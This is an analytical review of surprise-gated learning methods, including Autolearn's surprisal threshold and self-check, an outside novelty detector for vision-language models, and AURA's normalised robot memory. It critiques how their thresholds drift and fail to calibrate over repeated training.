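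The value of τ has little support. Choi gives no target false alarm rate and describes no separate set of known passages for calibration, so the test may have reused the passages that set the threshold. The groups' averages were about 0.95 apart with a Cohen's d of 3.52, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.27 within each group. If the known passages vary that much and their scores are normally distributed, a threshold of 1.65 flags about 7% of them, and a sample of 20 would still produce no false alarms about a quarter of the time. One of the real discoveries scored 1.66, so a slightly higher threshold would have missed it.

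### A self-check that keeps nothing out

Each flagged passage goes through a check before training:

1. With the passage in view, the model writes question-and-answer pairs, more of them if the passage scored higher. Some cover background facts, some ask whether a particular causal step is plausible, and some ask what would follow if the claim were true.
2. The model then grades each answer without seeing the passage.
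3. A failed answer about a causal step or a consequence ends the chain. A failed background answer doesn't.
4. The number of answers that passed, k, adjusts a setting of the training algorithm so that well-supported passages should have more influence.

All 39 passages in the table's last column passed at least one question, so all of them entered training. Choi left the remaining fabrication, which overlapped with a known topic, out of this count but included it in the training set. The 272 training items consisted of 211 question-and-answer pairs, 21 notes recording the model's uncertainty where a chain broke, and the original text of all 40 flagged passages, including the fabrications.

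The adjustment in step 4 made no detectable difference. Models trained with and without it both gave correct answers about the new discoveries in 31.1% of trials. A broken chain contributes fewer question-and-answer pairs, but only the surprisal threshold kept passages out of training altogether.

The gap between 14 of 20 and 13 of 19 is less than two percentage points, with a margin of error of about 29 points either way, so a larger test might find that the check has some power. That test would also have to deal with noise, since one passage passed 1 of 2 questions in one run and 18 of 18 in another. Choi attributes such swings to random variation in how the model writes the questions and grades the answers, and separately notes that the model often writes plausible answers from general knowledge without testing the passage's claims.

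One session of training on fabrications did no visible harm. The model correctly answered 8 of 19 questions about the fabricated topics both before training and after training at the lowest learning rate, and averaged nearly 10 at a higher rate. Choi defends self-checking as the only option for research too recent for any reference work to cover, but accepts that a model with systematically wrong beliefs will approve errors that agree with them. To address this, Choi suggests having models trained on different data check one another.

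### Why learned passages stop being flagged

Training lowers the surprisal of the passages a model trains on, so the gate should eventually stop flagging them. Choi calls this self-extinguishing and presents it as a strength, because the system stops spending effort on what it has learned. After three passes over the training set, the average score of the 20 discoveries fell from 2.184 to 1.993. Four of them dropped below 1.65, so the gate would skip them on a second reading.

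Five passages that the model never trained on also became less surprising. Their average score fell by 0.09, from 1.869 to 1.777, which is about half the drop for the trained passages. The last column below shows each passage's original score minus this general drop.

| Discovery | Score before | Score after | Score with only the general fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve cells in the heart | 1.66 | 1.51 | 1.57 |
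| Nobel prize for immunology | 1.72 | 1.57 | 1.63 |
| Renewable energy | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.64 |
| Exascale computing | 1.76 | 1.63 | 1.67 |

Three of the four would have crossed the threshold even if training had taught the model nothing specific to them. If the threshold had moved down by the same 0.09, to 1.56, only the passage about the heart would have counted as learned. Five held-out passages are too few to estimate the general fall precisely, and Choi doesn't report the known passages' scores after training, so it's unclear whether those fell by as much.

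A low score also depends more on wording than on knowledge. When Choi trained only on the question-and-answer pairs, without the passages, the model did about as well on most of the test questions, but surprisal fell by less. Choi concludes that the gate would flag the same passages again. Ordinary training on the raw text had the reverse effect, cutting the average score from 2.19 to 0.62, which Choi attributes to memorised word sequences.

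The same problem affects a second report of a discovery the model has already learned. Choi found that even after training, paraphrases stating the same facts in completely different words had about 2.1 times the perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal) of the originals, which adds roughly 0.74 to the score. A paraphrase of a learned discovery would therefore score around 2.7, higher than most discoveries score on first reading. A threshold high enough to treat such a paraphrase as familiar would miss most new discoveries.

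### The threshold after many rounds

The same weights produce the score, determine what counts as known and grade the passage's claims, so the other roles don't correct a mistake in one of them. Once a fabrication enters training, it becomes easier to predict and agrees better with the model's other answers. If the engineer later resets τ using whatever now scores as known, learned fabrications will influence the new value. This is self-poisoning with the model's weights as the bank, and no one has measured the feedback. The gate admits everything unfamiliar, so the starting impurity is the fabricated share of unfamiliar text, which was half in this test.

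Choi states that τ drifts as the model learns and needs periodic recalibration, and lists an adjustable threshold as future work. The experiments cover a single training session with τ fixed, so they don't show how large the drift is or whether recalibration would work.

The results from that session suggest that a gate with a fixed threshold would eventually ignore passages the model had never seen, so the system would look as if it had finished learning. If every session lowered the scores of untrained passages by the same 4.9%, a new passage that starts at the held-out average of 1.869 would fall below 1.65 after three sessions, and one that starts at 2.184 would do so after six. The later falls would probably be smaller, because some of the first one must come from the model adapting to the style of science reporting, which it can do only once.

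Forgetting has the opposite effect. After training, the model did clearly worse on three test questions, including one about keratin where its accuracy fell from 100% to about 70%. If the model also predicts old passages less well, their scores rise and false alarms increase.

An engineer could separate these effects by keeping a set of known passages out of training and rescoring them after every session. Twenty passages, as in Choi's test, would be just enough for a 5% target, since a threshold at the highest of 20 scores gives a false alarm rate of 1 in 21. That would control false alarms on material the model knew from the start, but not on what it has learned since. The fair held-out examples of a learned discovery are other people's accounts of it, and the paraphrase result suggests that those would score as new.

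### A detector outside the model

Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, takes the novelty decision away from the model that answers. The system wraps a vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text, and lets users teach it new concepts in conversation:

1. A separate encoder with frozen weights turns the image or question into a vector.
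2. The system finds the most similar concept among those that users have taught it.
3. It compares that similarity with the usual similarity between unrelated concepts, and subtracts the rescaled value from 1. The result is the novelty score.
4. Below 0.35, the prompt tells the model to answer from the stored fact. Between 0.35 and 0.65, it tells the model to hedge. Above 0.65, it tells the model to say that the concept is new and ask the user to explain it.
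5. The user's explanation goes into the store.

The system didn't work without the calibration in Step 3. Even unrelated concepts had a raw similarity of about 0.72, so one unfamiliar image got a novelty score of only 0.39. That put it in the hedging band, and the model began to invent an identity for it. After rescaling, known concepts scored about 0.14 and new ones about 1.0.

To compare this detector with the model's own confidence, Mouchon drew 15 concepts the system had been taught and 15 it hadn't, and repeated the draw eight times.

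| Source of the score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Outside detector | 0.966 |
| Model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100 | 0.618 |
| Probability the model gave to "yes, I know" over "no" | 0.292 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so 0.292 means the model usually put more probability on "yes" for a concept it had not been taught than for one it had. Mouchon attributes this to the model answering "yes" as confidently for invented concepts as for real ones, but equal confidence would give an AUROC of about 0.5. When the model sampled its replies instead of choosing the most likely words, its stated confidence fell to 0.51.

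The comparison favours the outside detector because "known" here means that the concept is in the store, and the detector measures closeness to the store, so it only has to look the concept up. The pool also mixed invented terms with people, places and technical items. If the model knew any of the untaught concepts from its original training, its confidence in them was justified but counted as an error. The result is good evidence that this system should consult its store before answering. It is much weaker evidence about whether an outside detector could tell what is in a model's weights, which is what Autolearn would need.

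### What the outside detector depends on

The encoder needs no updating unless someone replaces it. Replacing it would mean setting a new baseline for unrelated concepts and re-encoding every stored concept.

The store, however, changes with every lesson while the baseline stays fixed. As in SAGE, a larger store makes an accidental close match more likely. If similarities between unrelated concepts are normally distributed, the highest of 15 is typically 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. As the store grew, the scores of new concepts would slowly drift towards the hedging band and then the familiar one. The separation test had 15 taught concepts, and the largest store Mouchon describes for this system held 50 facts, so both were too small to reveal the drift.

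Mouchon also built an image classifier whose outside detector has the opposite problem. A small network learns to predict the frozen encoder's full output from a partly masked image, and its error is the novelty score. The network trains on a starting set of classes, which also sets the threshold. It separated images of unseen classes from images of those classes with an AUROC between 0.93 and 1.0. As described, the network is not retrained after that, so an image of a class the classifier has since learned would still score as novel, and the gate would keep storing it. Mouchon didn't test what happens to the gate when the starting classes change.

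If a model learns by updating its weights, a detector outside the model would have to keep a record of everything the model trained on. The detector could flag whatever is missing from the record, but it would overlook anything the model had forgotten and flag facts the model had worked out from other facts. Moving the detector outside keeps training from changing the score, but the score is useful only while the record matches what the model can do.

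In a follow-up, *Surprise-Gated Memory for Live Speaker Diarization*, Mouchon and Lainault (2026) use the same kind of gate to work out who is speaking in a live recording. The gate compares each voice with the speakers heard so far, and a new voice gets its own entry. They set the thresholds once on development recordings of meetings, then tested them unchanged on other meetings and on a collection of broadcasts and interviews.

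In the test meetings, only 0.1% of the gate's decisions opened a new entry for someone already heard. But the detector's AUROC on the development data was 0.866. If the scores for new and known voices were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold strict enough for 0.1% false alarms would catch only about 6% of new voices at first hearing. Mouchon and Lainault don't report the miss rate. They measured false alarms only on meetings, so the broadcasts don't directly test the threshold.

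The error rate in assigning speech to speakers is an indirect measure of the gate's performance. With regular re-clustering of everything heard so far, errors on the broadcasts fell from 9.9% for a simple one-threshold system to 8.0%. Without re-clustering, the gate did better than the simple system on the meetings but worse on the broadcasts, at 11.1%. The gain on the broadcasts therefore came from correcting the gate's decisions later. The system also wipes its memory after every recording, so the memory never grows enough to disturb the threshold.

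### Dividing surprise by its own recent average

Another approach leaves the score inside the learner and corrects its scale. *AURA* (Chen, 2026) applies it to a robot's memory rather than a language model. The memory is a small, fixed-size matrix that the robot's controller reads at every step, and a gate controls when it is written to.

At each step, AURA's memory predicts part of the incoming observation, and the size of the error is the surprise. AURA normalises the surprise by subtracting the running mean of past errors and dividing by their running standard deviation. A small network then takes the normalised surprise, the observation and the memory's last output, and produces a probability. AURA writes to memory if the probability is above one half.

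The normalisation corrects for changes that affect all errors alike. A nearly empty memory predicts badly and a full one better, so with a fixed cut-off on the raw error, the model would write to memory constantly at first and seldom later. If every error halves, the mean and the standard deviation halve too, and the normalised values stay the same. Like any rescaling, the normalisation can't help when training brings the errors on new and old inputs closer together.

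It also makes the gate respond to change rather than unfamiliarity. Suppose the running mean moves 1% of the way towards each new error, and the errors suddenly rise by five standard deviations because the robot has entered an unlit room. The first input there scores 5, the hundredth about 1.8 and the five-hundredth almost 0, whether or not the memory has learned anything about the room. If the light instead fades over 5,000 steps and the errors rise by the same total amount, the score never exceeds 0.1 because the running mean rises with them, although the raw error would have shown the problem.

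Averaging over the whole history would discount old errors more slowly and catch more of a gradual change. But it would also compare current errors with those from a version of the memory that no longer exists, as the pooled scores did in Herzog and colleagues' malware simulation. One remedy is to keep a second average, frozen from a period when the system was working well, and raise an alarm when the two averages diverge.

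A threshold that moves with recent errors can miss important text. *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (2026) examines why a surprise-gated memory for long documents failed. The gate stored tokens whose error passed a percentile that moved with recent errors. When the fact to remember came a tenth of the way into the document, the gate stored 0–1% of the fact's tokens, compared with 49–66% when it came halfway through documents of 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. Early on, the memory had not yet adapted to anything, so every token produced a large error and the important ones didn't stand out. A gate that restarts its statistics after each model update could miss important tokens in the same way after every update.

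### How much the AURA tests show

Chen set a target for how often the gate should write and penalised the gate in training for exceeding it. In the test with a real robot-control model, the target was 17.5% of steps, but the gate wrote on 28.1% in training and 14.2% in the simulated tasks that followed, so normalising the surprise didn't hold the write rate steady.

The robot completed 14 of 60 tasks with the gated memory, 13 when it wrote to memory at every step, and 14 when it never wrote. Chen concludes that the gate doesn't hurt. Since the memory made no difference to success, these tasks can't show whether the gate allowed writes at the right moments.

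An artificial task makes the gate easier to assess, because the important steps are labelled. The gate's average probability of writing was 0.83 on those steps and 0.32 on filler. Important steps made up about 10% of the sequence, but the gate wrote on about 24% of all steps, so more than half of its writes must have been on filler. That test used one trained gate. Chen ran a different, harder recall task with several random starts, and one gate fell to chance accuracy, then did so again when that run was repeated.

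The longest run lasted 100,000 steps, but Chen used it only to check that the memory stayed at 4,224 bytes. Chen doesn't report whether the gate's decisions were as accurate at the end as at the start.

### Larger models and repeated recalibration

Choi repeated the Autolearn pipeline on models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The largest produced 90 training items, compared with 272 for the main model. Choi attributes the difference to a stricter self-check. The comparison doesn't show whether the stricter check was better at stopping fabrications or how any threshold changed over time.

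*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) measured how far surprisal scores move in models of up to 27 billion parameters that learn continuously while reading. Each model scored 128 tokens, took one training step on them, then moved to the next 128. On 98 books of 32,000 tokens each, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had an average surprisal of 2.98 in the first tenth and 2.86 in the last, compared with 3.11 and 3.10 for the same model with frozen weights.

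A threshold set on the frozen model would have been about 0.24 too high by the end of a book, while Autolearn's threshold was only about 0.5 below the average discovery. The 27-billion-parameter model drifted by only 0.019. Saka attributes this to the model's design, in which most layers already update an internal state as they read and leave little for the training step to add. An engineer therefore can't reuse a drift allowance from one kind of model on another. Saka also tried making the size of the training step depend on surprise and rejected the idea. The weights were reset to their original values before each book, so drift could not accumulate across books.

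*SuRe* (2025) ranks old texts by surprise to choose which ones a model should rehearse while it learns new tasks, so it needs no threshold. Ranking still has a calibration problem, because scores computed before training tend to be higher than scores computed afterwards. A text that scored 2.2 before training would outrank one that scored 2.1 afterwards, even if the first would now score 1.9. *SuRe* compares scoring before and after training, and also recomputes the scores at each rehearsal. Its formula assumes that scores never rise as training continues, but they can rise when the model forgets.

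*CLOSE* (2026), a system that corrects image descriptions, has the most regular recalibration schedule. It gives each object that a vision-language model mentions a risk score and refuses the mention if the score exceeds a threshold. It resets the threshold every 10 images and retrains the scorer every 100, using only earlier images and no human labels. The threshold is a quantile of the stored scores from earlier mentions. With a target refusal rate of 5% and 999 stored mentions, the actual rate should stay between 4.9% and 5.1% if the stored mentions and the new one are exchangeable.

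That condition fails if the scorer has trained on the same mentions that set the threshold, which would probably push the true refusal rate above the target. The guarantee also covers only how often the system refuses, not how often it is right. If the model starts inventing twice as many objects, a threshold reset this way will still produce a 5% refusal rate.
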